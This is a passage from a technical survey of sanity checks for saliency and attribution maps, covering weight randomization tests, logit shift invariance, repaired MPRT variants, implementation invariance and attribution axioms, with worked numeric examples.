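A map can also pass because it depends on weights that have no effect on the prediction. Most classifiers first compute a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this number can depend on the input. Adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged but adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

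If a classifier with two features has the logits x₁ and −x₁, the probability of the first class depends only on x₁. Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes the gradient of the first logit from (1, 0) to (1, 5). The map then shows x₂ as five times as important as x₁, even though changing x₂ cannot alter either probability.

Suppose the 5 is a weight in a unit that feeds both logits equally, so the weight doesn't affect any prediction, and the tester randomizes only that weight. If its new value is 0.2, the map changes from (1, 5) to (1, 0.2). This reverses the order of the two features and gives a rank correlation of −1, so the map looks extremely sensitive to the weight.

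Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made a similar change to VGG19, a large image classifier. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer and added 10 times that sum to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Grad-CAM maps of the probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas show these maps for only a handful of pictures, but the probabilities stay the same for every image because adding the same amount to every logit does not affect them.

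The map (1, 5) is faithful to the logit, which rises by 5 for each unit of x₂. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that passing weight randomization is sufficient for faithfulness only if it is supposed to explain the class probabilities. The previous example doesn't have this limitation, because its random scores don't describe any output.

But people usually look at a map to find out why the network chose one class over another. A logit is the sum of its class's log-probability and a term that is the same for every class. Only the log-probability is about that choice. In the example, at x₁ = 0, the map (1, 5) splits into (1, 0) for the log-probability and (0, 5) for the shared term.

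It isn't clear how large the shared term is in ordinary networks. Lerma and Lucas note that training cannot correct the shift they added, because it has no effect on the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. They tested this by training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that pushed the implicit model towards the real distribution of images. They report that a closer match made the gradients more structured and more explanatory, and that a worse match did the opposite. But the extra term also lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. If they are right, a clear map for "dog" may partly show what the network has learned about how dogs look, whether or not this helped it tell the dog from a cat.

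Explaining the difference between two logits removes the shared term. In the example, the gradient of this difference is (2, 0), which correctly leaves out x₂. Explaining the probability also works, but probabilities flatten near 0 and 1, so their slopes nearly vanish when the network is confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that attribution studies often don't make clear whether they explain logits or probabilities. In its experiments, methods related to Grad-CAM tended to do better on probabilities, and those related to Integrated Gradients on logits.

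### A method designed to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, modified existing methods to pass the checks. They observed that, given a handwritten 3, gradient times input shows the 3 in the map for every digit class, including the wrong ones. They therefore compute a map for every class and keep only the pixels where the chosen class stands out.

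Gupta and Arora need the scores for different classes to be comparable, so they rely on completeness, the rule that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Gradient times input satisfies this rule, with a baseline of zero, in a ReLU network without bias terms. In such a network, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies each logit by the same number, so the scores add up to the logit. VGG-19 has bias terms, but for a randomly selected image they found a roughly linear relation between the logits and the sums of the scores.

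The rule for each pixel is as follows. If the chosen class gives the pixel a positive score, the pixel keeps it only if no other class gives a higher one. If the score is negative, the pixel keeps it only if no other class gives a lower one. Every other pixel gets zero. Here the network has chosen "dog":

| Pixel | Dog | Cat | Car | Final map for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
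| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

With random weights, no class has an advantage, so the chosen class rarely has the highest or lowest score at a pixel. Gupta and Arora estimate that a pixel becomes zero with probability 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of classes. This slightly understates how many pixels stay nonzero, because a score is kept if it is either the highest or the lowest. If the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, about 2/k of them are kept. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, that is still only about two scores in a thousand, so the map is almost blank.

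They found that, with this rule, randomizing any layer of VGG-19, even the last one alone, made the map of a bird almost blank, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. The rule also removed much of the bird from maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG-16. In the label-randomization test, it removed the outline of a 3 on a network that had learned shuffled labels to more than 98% accuracy. They judged all of these results by eye.

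Passing the test shows that the map depends on differences between classes, which is not true of many maps. It is weaker evidence that the map is right about the trained network. Gupta and Arora describe their maps of the trained network as comparable in quality to those of gradient times input, which had failed the test. The main improvement is in the maps of random networks, which users do not need.

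The table shows why the new map may be less accurate. If the model is linear with no bias, the original scores are exact, and dog's four scores add up to its logit of 0.5. The final map adds up to 0.2 because it drops two real contributions. It doesn't explain dog's lead over cat either, since it shows 0.6 for pixel A, which contributes 0.4 to that lead. The rule also fails to remove a large shared term. If a pixel adds 5.01 to the dog logit and 5.00 to every other logit, dog has the highest score and the map shows 5.01, although only the 0.01 difference affects the probabilities.

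Gupta and Arora argue that the rule keeps useful information. In a well-trained network, the chosen class's logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so its gradient is more closely aligned with the image. In simulations with random vectors, a substantial part of the logit remained after the competition. This makes it plausible that the map is not empty, but does not establish that the remaining scores are correct.

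A more extreme example is a method that first checks the network's accuracy on some labelled photographs, then returns the edges of the image if accuracy is above 50% and random scores otherwise. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that randomizing one layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.001, whether randomization started at the input or the output. The method would therefore switch to random scores at the first step and pass easily, even though its map of the trained network would show only edges.

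### Averaging out the noise

Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs to the test. Smoothed MPRT deals with noise by averaging maps before comparing them:

1. Make N copies of the image and add a different sample of random noise to each.
2. Compute a map for every copy with the trained network, and average them.
3. Do the same with the randomized network.
4. Compute the SSIM between the two averages.

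They tried values of N up to 300 and recommend 50, because the results changed little beyond that. They also randomized the network from the input upwards.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods considerably and hardly affected guided backpropagation or LRP with the positive-only rule. This supports the claim that noise had been helping the gradient methods. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap, or averaging left much of the noise in place.

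Averaging would expose the edge detector with added noise. Over 50 runs, the variance of the noise falls from 0.045 to 0.0009 while the edges remain. If the noise in the copies doesn't disturb the edges, the SSIM rises from 0.11 to about 0.86. Purely random scores would still pass, because they have no fixed pattern for averaging to reveal. The average of 50 random maps is another random map, unrelated to the average of 50 others. Its scores have a smaller range, but Hedström and colleagues rescale every map before comparing them, which restores the range when the scores average zero.

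The repair also changes what the test measures, because users see the noisy map, not an average of 50. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing the noise first may give unrepresentative results. The results also depend on the direction of randomization. Every method looked more sensitive when they started at the input, including guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected when they started at the output. This is expected of a method that depends mainly on the early filters, but a tester who only starts at the input could miss its insensitivity to the later layers.

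### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

Efficient MPRT avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and calculates the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Hedström and colleagues measure a map's complexity by sorting its scores into 100 bins and computing the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the scores in bin i. Entropy is zero when all the scores fall into one bin and highest when they are spread evenly. If 90% of the scores in a trained network's map are in one bin and 10% are in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map is spread evenly over ten bins, its entropy is 2.30, and the test score is about 6.1. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network is less certain of its output, so its map should contain less information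 and look more disordered.

Purely random attributions are equally disordered before and after randomization, so they now score about zero. So do an edge map with random noise added and random attributions seeded by the weights. The repair was less decisive in practice. When Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods and a random map on four combinations of network and dataset, the random map ranked lower than on the original test, but not always last. In some cases Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below it by small margins.

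The measure also ignores where the scores are. Shuffling a correct map's scores around the image would make the map useless but leave its entropy unchanged, so applying the same shuffle to both networks' maps would not change the test result. A correct map can also score badly. If new weights change a linear model's gradient from (1, 10) to (10, 1), both maps are correct, but their entropy is equal, so the score is zero.

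Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this test. The analysis by Nie and colleagues suggests a reason mostly unrelated to faithfulness. Guided backpropagation fills in the flat areas of an image only when the weights are random, which would raise the entropy by spreading the scores over more bins.

The competition-based method would probably have the opposite problem. Its map of a random network is almost blank, so nearly all the attribution scores are in one bin and the entropy falls. The method would get a negative score for the behaviour that lets it pass the original test. Yet a blank map seems reasonable for a network that has learned nothing, and arguably better than a disordered one.

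Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each version of the test was. They checked whether its scores and rankings stayed stable under minor changes to the images or weights and shifted under disruptive changes, then combined the results into a reliability score from 0 to 1. The smoothed and efficient versions were each more reliable than the original in 12 of 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. Reliability ranged from 0.523 to 0.691 for the original, 0.533 to 0.688 for the smoothed version and 0.548 to 0.740 for the efficient version. A reliable test may still measure something other than faithfulness, so these results don't show that passing a repaired version is stronger evidence of faithfulness.

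Neither repair deals with weights that don't affect the prediction. In the example with two logits, the gradient is (1, 5) for every noisy copy, so averaging changes nothing, and entropy doesn't account for the class probabilities. Explaining a different output solves that problem. The edge detector with a switch also passes both versions. Random scores remain unrelated to the edges after averaging. They are also spread over many more bins than the scores in an edge map, which are mostly close to zero, so the efficient version would even give the detector a high score.

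## Faithful maps that fail weight randomization

Some weight changes make no difference to what a network computes. For example, the network w₂·ReLU(w₁·x) has one hidden unit. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 5, it returns 5 × 6 = 30 for x = 3. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ gives 2.5 × 12, which is still 30, and the output is unchanged for every other x too. The slope at x = 3 is still 10, and x still contributes 30. A map that is faithful to the function must therefore stay the same, so it would fail any test that requires it to change.

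### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed implementation invariance, the rule that networks with the same function must get identical maps. They defend it on the grounds that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, which does not involve the network's wiring.

Gradients satisfy the rule because, by the chain rule, they multiply the slopes along the way from input to output. In the example, the product is 10 both before the change (5 × 2) and after it (2.5 × 4). Integrated Gradients also satisfies the rule because it depends only on the function's gradients.

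Layer-wise relevance propagation does not. Take the two networks that return the larger input, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). For the input (3, 1), the positive-only rule gives them different maps:

- In the first network, the output of 3 is the sum of 1 from x₂ and 2 from the ReLU. The ReLU passes its whole share to x₁, the only feature that pushed it up, so the map is (2, 1).
- In the second network, the ReLU is off. All the credit goes to x₁, so the map is (3, 0).

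Setting x₂ to zero would not change the output of either network, so the score of 1 for x₂ comes from the wiring rather than from the function the networks compute.

Sundararajan and colleagues say that DeepLIFT also breaks the rule, because it replaces slopes with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule fails in general. But the formula they print holds for a simple chain of units, because the middle difference cancels, so a violation requires a network in which several units feed the same one.

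*Hidden Monotonicity* rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks that have only non-negative weights, without changing its output. The split relies on the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. The gradient of the difference is still the original gradient, but the gradient of one part alone depends on how the split divides the function, as does relevance propagated through the split network. The paper uses these quantities to build new maps and reports that they are more expressive than maps of the original network. Under implementation invariance, a difference between maps that comes only from the rewriting cannot be information about the function.

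Randomly drawn weights will almost never produce an equivalent network. These examples therefore refute only the claim that a faithful map must change whenever the weights do. That requirement can apply only to weight changes that alter the network's behaviour. Even then, the correct maps before and after the change may be quite similar, which matters because testers usually judge maps by how similar they are.

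### Correct maps of partly random networks

Binder and colleagues explain why a faithful map can stay similar when a tester randomizes weights from the output layer down. The network is f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the upper layers, which the tester randomizes. If φ does not respond to a feature, no choice of g can make the output respond to it. A faithful map therefore gives this feature a score of zero before and after randomization.

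Shared zeros greatly increase some similarity scores. Suppose two long maps of absolute scores have zeros in the same places, covering a fraction z of the features, and are otherwise unrelated. Their rank correlation is then about

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²).

If the lower layers ignore half the features, this is already 0.86.

Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomized the rest with five different seeds. In maps made with relevance propagation, the outlines of a fish, a flagstick and a ball stayed visible, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed faint. When they explained the output of the lower layers directly, the lake and the grass were already faint.

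The argument is sound for features that the lower layers ignore completely, but weaker for features they respond to slightly, because random upper layers could amplify a slight response. The pictures are weaker evidence than the argument. Binder and colleagues used a rule in the convolutional layers that favours positive contributions, and the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found in such rules could also have kept the maps similar.

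Skip connections can preserve part of the function itself. A residual network, or ResNet, is a stack of blocks, and each block adds its result to a copy of its own input. The copy travels along a skip connection, which usually has no weights to randomize. If the tester randomizes one layer inside a block, and the layers above it are roughly linear near the input, the output splits into two parts:

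f(x) = A(x; θ) + B(x)

Only A depends on the randomized weights θ. Suppose B(x) is 8x₁ + 3x₂, and randomization changes A from x₁ − x₂ to −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The gradient map then goes from (9, 2) to (7.5, 3.5). Both maps are exact, and they rank the features in the same order.

Binder and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-34 when they randomized a convolutional layer in its last block. For the images they show, the 1,000 class scores before and after randomization were clearly correlated, and the maps were largely the same. They used relevance propagation to separate each map into the part that came through the skip connection and the part that came through the randomized layer. The first part hardly changed, and the second changed a great deal but was too weak to affect the total much.

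This argument applies to randomizing a single layer. Cascading randomization starts with the final layer, which combines everything below it into class scores, so B also changes. A ResNet's skip connections therefore cannot explain why a faithful map would stay the same throughout a full cascade.

### Strong activations tend to stay dominant

Binder and colleagues' remaining argument is about chance. Suppose a unit receives two groups of non-negative activations, and every activation in the large group is at least K times as big as every activation in the small group. The tester gives them all new weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. Theorem 2 concerns the probability that the small group nevertheless contributes at least as much as the large one. If the large group's total contribution is positive, this probability is at most

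(1/π) · arctan(√(n_S/n_L) / K),

where n_S and n_L are the numbers of activations in the small and large groups. The main text of the paper presents this as the exact probability, but the proof in the supplement establishes only an upper bound.

In the proof, each group's total is a normal random variable with mean zero and a spread that depends on the sum of the squared activations in the group. The ratio of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The bound is the area of the tail above 1. With K = 10 and groups of equal size, the bound is arctan(0.1)/π, or about 3.2%.

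The bound depends on the size of the groups. If the group with weak contributions has 100 times as many members, the bound rises to 25%, because many weak contributions can add up. But a person looking at a map compares the brightness of regions, which is closer to an average per pixel. For averages, the ratio under the square root is inverted, so the bound for the same groups falls to about 0.3%.

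To estimate the bound in practice, Binder and colleagues measured activations in ResNet-50 and two other trained classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared the strongest 5 to 15% of activations in each layer with the weakest 10 to 50% and described the resulting probabilities as rather low. In some layers of ResNet-50, the weaker half of the activations was so close to zero that the probability was also almost zero.

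The theorem is about activations in one unit, so applying it to attribution maps takes a further step. Suppose two inputs both contribute positively to the same unit and feed nothing else. Binder and colleagues show that gradient times input, Shapley values and a version of relevance propagation all give a larger score to the input that contributes more. The plain gradient lacks this property because it measures how quickly the output changes with each input, not how much each input contributes. For whole networks, Binder and colleagues rely on experiments like the one with VGG-16.

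In the investment model, with $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, suppose a tester replaces the weights 1.05 and 10 with two independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The probability that x₁ still makes the larger contribution in absolute size is 1 − (2/π)·arctan(0.01), or about 99.4%. Gradient times input would therefore almost always rank x₁ first again, while the gradient map would do so only half the time. Both maps would be right, because the first ranks inputs by contribution and the second by weight. But both new weights are positive only a quarter of the time, so a tester who looks at the signs will usually notice that the model has changed.

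### Missing signs and black pixels

Integrated Gradients got a bad reputation partly because testers discarded the signs of its attributions. Before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained ones. They conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps, and that a network's architecture shapes these features even when its weights are random. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*.

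They traced the result for Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits to two choices in the workshop paper's analysis, which used absolute scores and included pixels that were black in the image. The baseline was also black, so these pixels scored zero whatever the weights were. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so any two maps of the same image share at least that many zeros. With z = 0.8, the formula for shared zeros gives a rank correlation of 0.98 for maps that are otherwise unrelated.

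Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 images:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute scores, only pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | 0 |

The correlation of 0.4 comes from multiplying by the input, which tends to give bright pixels bigger scores even if the slopes are random. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same images by unrelated random vectors, the average correlation was 0.424.

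The maps also differ in their totals. By completeness, each map's scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline, and this sum fell towards zero as the network lost its ability to recognise the digit. The usual display hides this because it rescales each map to the full range of brightness, which makes a map with a tiny total look as strong as any other.

A pixel that equals its baseline value cannot have contributed to the change from the baseline, so the shared zeros are correct. A perfectly faithful map of how much each pixel contributed would also have failed the unsigned comparison on MNIST. This does not show that Integrated Gradients is faithful, and Sundararajan and Taly say they are not trying to show that such methods are trustworthy. They also concede that people look at pictures, not lists of scores. Someone who sees only an unsigned heatmap cannot tell the trained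 network from the random one, even if the signed scores behind it are correct. Adebayo and colleagues addressed the criticism in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reports rank correlations with and without signs.

### Images and text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested Integrated Gradients with and without its usual multiplication by the distance from the baseline. On the image classifier Inception, maps made without the multiplication looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the usual version.

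They then randomized BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Here the maps changed with either version, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero. They attribute this to how language models represent words. Each word, or piece of a word, enters the network as a long list of numbers, and they add up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in this sum. The lists also have no visible structure like the outline of a bird, so the multiplier has little to carry over from the input to the map.

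An attribution method can therefore fail weight randomization on photographs without failing it on text. But this contrast depends on the measure, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used signed rank correlation for both, the results were close to zero for both. The difference between images and text is mainly in the visible structure that SSIM picks up. The averages cover only ten examples of each.

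They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier to see how much structure comes from the input. The comparison is useful, but the map without the multiplier gives an average rate for each feature instead of an amount. Because it measures a different quantity, it is not a corrected version of the other map, and it may pass the randomization test for that reason alone.

### How the task affects the result

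A method can also fail the test because of what the network has learned to do. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit. Its correct map could then look much the same, and the similarity would not show whether the attribution method is faithful.

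They describe the problem with a causal diagram. The task determines which model the tester trains and which images the tester explains, and both the model and the image affect the map. To estimate the effect of the model alone, they average over tasks:

effect(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the map for image x and model M, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is the random model. P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test uses only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

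Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder, which is not quite the right word. The test compares two maps of the same image, so the task cannot affect the map through the choice of image. The formula shows that the effect of random weights differs between tasks, which is all they need for their argument.

They built several tasks in which the network had to use something other than the most obvious object, and tested the plain gradient and guided backpropagation on them.

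- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete. For complete digits, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained and random networks clearly differed.
- They added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits. One network learned to recognise the digit and another to recognise the change to the image, each with a test accuracy of 99%. Both methods highlighted the relevant object.
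- They joined two small ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and always used the label from the first of two groups of classes. A ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 77% on this task. In the example they show, both methods highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random one.

The design of these tasks shows roughly what a correct map should look like, which is rarely known for image classifiers. Guided backpropagation passed and highlighted the right things.

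Yona and Greenfeld's result does not overturn the earlier case against guided backpropagation. They compared trained networks with completely random ones and designed the tasks so that the early layers would differ. Guided backpropagation maps depend mainly on those layers, so they should change. The evidence also consists of example pictures without similarity scores. Still, the result shows that failure on one natural task is a poor reason to reject a method for every task.

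Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model. But they argue that this requirement may be too weak to distinguish the existing methods once testers control for the task.

### What remains of the necessity claim

Binder and colleagues do not reject weight randomization either, and would keep it as a yes-or-no check. But it is possible to state more precisely how much change faithfulness requires. For a given input, let D be the distance between the correct maps of the trained and randomized networks. If a method's map is within ε of the correct map for each network, its two maps must differ by between D − 2ε and D + 2ε. In the example with the skip connection, the correct maps were (9, 2) and (7.5, 3.5), so D is about 2.1. A method with an error of at most 0.5 must produce maps that differ by between 1.1 and 3.1. A method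 that gives both networks the same map has an error of at least 1.06 on one of them.

So a faithful map has to pass the test only under certain conditions. It must change if the new weights alter the quantity it reports at that input by more than the map's margin of error allows. It should change by about as much as that quantity does, so too much change is also a sign of error. When D is zero, as in the example with one hidden unit, a faithful map need not change at all.

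D also depends on how detailed the map is. In the investment example, a map that names only the investment with the largest contribution would almost never change, and it would nearly always be correct. A faithful map can therefore fail even a yes-or-no check if it is coarse enough.

For a large network, the tester usually doesn't know D. The main exception is a map of slopes, since the gradient can be computed exactly for both networks. Otherwise, a tester can at least compare the outputs before and after randomization, as Binder and colleagues did with the class scores of ResNet-34. If the outputs barely change, the maps may not need to change either. Binder and colleagues also suggest leaving out features that the untouched layers ignore, and leaving out the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They admit that both fixes are hard to define formally, or would need a different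 version for each architecture.

Despite all these qualifications, an edge detector fails, and so does guided backpropagation on the later layers, because their maps barely change even where the correct maps clearly differ.

More recent work, such as the survey by Sarpong and Commey, reports the test with some of these qualifications. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that some maps keep their structure even when the whole network is randomized. On a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches, one version of relevance propagation produced maps that had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. On VGG-16, the correlation for another version was 0.341, even though that version did best on a removal test. The paper counts these results as failures, stating that "the map-level failure stands".

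However, it also treats the backward pass as a set of paths from the output to the input, each with a probability, and measures how far these probabilities shift when the weights change. This distance is 0 if the paths and their probabilities are identical and 1 if the two networks share no paths. The distance rose sharply with the first randomized layer and then stayed near the level for fully random networks, even where the maps remained similar. Some of the information about the weights in the backward pass is therefore lost when the method reduces it to one score per pixel.

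This distance applies to the stricter standard of faithfulness to the network's internal computation. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged but sends the paths through different units. The distance would then generally be greater than zero, even though a map faithful to the function should not change.

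## Sensitivity to a single input feature

Weight randomization changes the model and keeps the input fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed rules for the opposite case, in which the input moves away from a baseline. Let F be the model's function, x the input, x′ the baseline and Aᵢ the score of feature i.

- Feature-sensitivity axiom: if x and x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0.
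- Dummy axiom: if changing feature i never changes the output, whatever values the other features have, then Aᵢ = 0.
- Completeness: the scores of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′).

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" calls the feature-sensitivity axiom Sensitivity(a) and the dummy axiom Sensitivity(b). Either is easy to satisfy alone. For every model, giving every feature a score of 1 satisfies the feature-sensitivity axiom, and giving every feature a score of 0 satisfies the dummy axiom.

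Sundararajan and colleagues say that completeness implies the feature-sensitivity axiom, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, its score must equal the whole change in the output. This assumes that unchanged features get a score of zero, which completeness alone doesn't guarantee. For F = x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), the attribution (0, 1) has the right total but assigns all of it to the unchanged feature. This can't happen with Integrated Gradients, which always gives unchanged features a score of zero.

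The feature-sensitivity axiom rarely applies to the heatmaps people look at, because it covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in a single feature. A photograph differs from a black baseline in thousands of pixels. The axiom is therefore more useful for testing a method on simple functions than for checking a particular heatmap.

### Where the output has levelled off

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the feature-sensitivity axiom with a function of one feature:

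f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the slope at x = 2 is 0. The gradient map therefore gives the only feature a score of zero, which violates the axiom. Gradient times input also gives zero (2 × 0), as does guided backpropagation, because the ReLU is off. Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, then multiplies by the distance of 2, which gives 1, the full change in output.

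The gradient is arguably unfaithful here, because the whole rise came from x and most readers would take a score of zero to mean that x was irrelevant. The gradient can also distort feature rankings. If the model were f(x₁) + 0.01·x₂, the gradient map at (2, 1) would be (0, 0.01), which would rank x₂ first although x₁ contributed 100 times as much.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, make the case for the gradient. They call a map s locally quantitatively faithful if it predicts the effect of small changes h to the input:

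F(x + h) = F(x) + h·s + e(h), where the error e(h) shrinks faster than h.

In the example, moving x from 2 to 2.1 leaves the output at 1. The gradient's score of 0 correctly predicts this, while a score of 1 predicts an output of 1.1. Potyka and colleagues prove that, for any differentiable classifier, the gradient is the only map that meets their definition. By this standard, Integrated Gradients is unfaithful at x = 2.

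The theorem is less decisive than it sounds, because the definition is almost word for word the textbook definition of a derivative. It shows that the gradient correctly measures the effect of small changes to a feature, but not that users should be asking about small changes. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that one could measure a feature's impact in other ways.

Potyka and colleagues also discuss functions that change direction, such as a classifier that flags unusual values with probability φ(x²), where φ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The slope is zero at x = 0, even though moving away from 0 in either direction raises the probability. They accept that a score of zero can mislead there, but argue that averaging can mislead too, by making the feature seem to push the output in one direction.

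Their classifier shows that averaging gradients along a path can completely hide a model's sensitivity to a feature. With a baseline of −1 and an input of 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.50 and climbs back to 0.73. The average slope is therefore zero, and Integrated Gradients gives the only feature a score of 0. Completeness requires this score because the output is the same at both ends. Yet the gradient at x = 1 is 0.39, so the model is quite responsive to x at that point.

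As in the investment example, the gradient gives slopes, while Integrated Gradients gives contributions. Contributions must satisfy the feature-sensitivity axiom, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, its contribution is the whole change in the output. Slopes need not satisfy it, and the gradient at x = 2 is a faithful map that violates it. Whether this map passes also depends on the choice of baseline, which isn't used to compute the gradient. With a baseline of 1.5, where the output is already 1, the axiom would not apply and the gradient would no longer violate it.

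Any nonzero attribution also satisfies the axiom, however small. In the flattened function from Sarpong and Commey, the slope is tiny but not zero, so the gradient passes even though it misses nearly all of the feature's contribution.

Confusing slopes with contributions can spoil an experiment. Potyka and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three datasets and computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and the model's weights. The gradient scored 1.000 on all three. SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values, scored 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272, and they conclude that its scores can be highly misleading. But the weights are rates, and Shapley values are amounts. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the formula for a linear model with weights βᵢ and average feature values μᵢ:

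φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

The sign of φᵢ flips when a feature drops below its average, while the weight stays the same. Even exact Shapley values could therefore have a low correlation with the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that SHAP described the models incorrectly.

### Two features that can replace each other

The feature-sensitivity axiom also misses errors caused by redundancy. For example, max(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). Occlusion resets one feature at a time, and the output stays at 1 in both cases, so each feature receives an attribution of 0. The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the features can switch from baseline to input. The first feature to switch raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each receives 1/2.

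The axiom doesn't apply here because two features differ from the baseline. When only one feature differs, resetting it restores the baseline output, so occlusion attributes the full change in output to that feature. Occlusion therefore satisfies the axiom for every function, even though it gives zero attribution to both of the features that max depends on.

Each zero correctly gives the effect of losing that feature alone, which is what occlusion measures. The zeros are wrong only if someone adds them up and concludes that losing both features would make no difference. Checking completeness would reveal this mistake, since the scores add up to 0 and the output changed by 1. But it would also rule out a correct list of single-feature effects, just as it rules out a correct list of slopes. A faithful map needs to satisfy completeness only if it divides up a total.

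Integrated Gradients has no definite answer in this case, because the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the line x₁ = x₂, where the function has no gradient. Common software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. With this convention, Integrated Gradients would attribute the output to x₂ alone if the network computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and to x₁ alone if it computes x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so even implementation invariance fails.

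Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, describe the two features as each sufficient for the output but not individually necessary. They add a third feature, x₃, that the function ignores, set all three to 1, and compare three possible maps:

| Map | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If a tester removes features in descending order of score, the output falls after three removals for maps A and B and after two for map C. The test therefore can't distinguish A from B, although A ranks the ignored feature, x₃, first and B ranks a sufficient one first. Both maps violate the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for x₃. All three maps satisfy completeness. Map C also satisfies the dummy axiom, but it gives x₁ twice the score of x₂ even though the two features play the same role in the function.

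An attribution map that is meant to describe the model's function must satisfy the dummy axiom, which assigns zero attribution to any feature that never affects the output. Such a feature has zero slope, zero contribution and zero removal effect, so the requirement is the same whichever of these the map is meant to measure. The axiom constrains little in large networks, because they respond at least slightly to most of their inputs and so have few such features.

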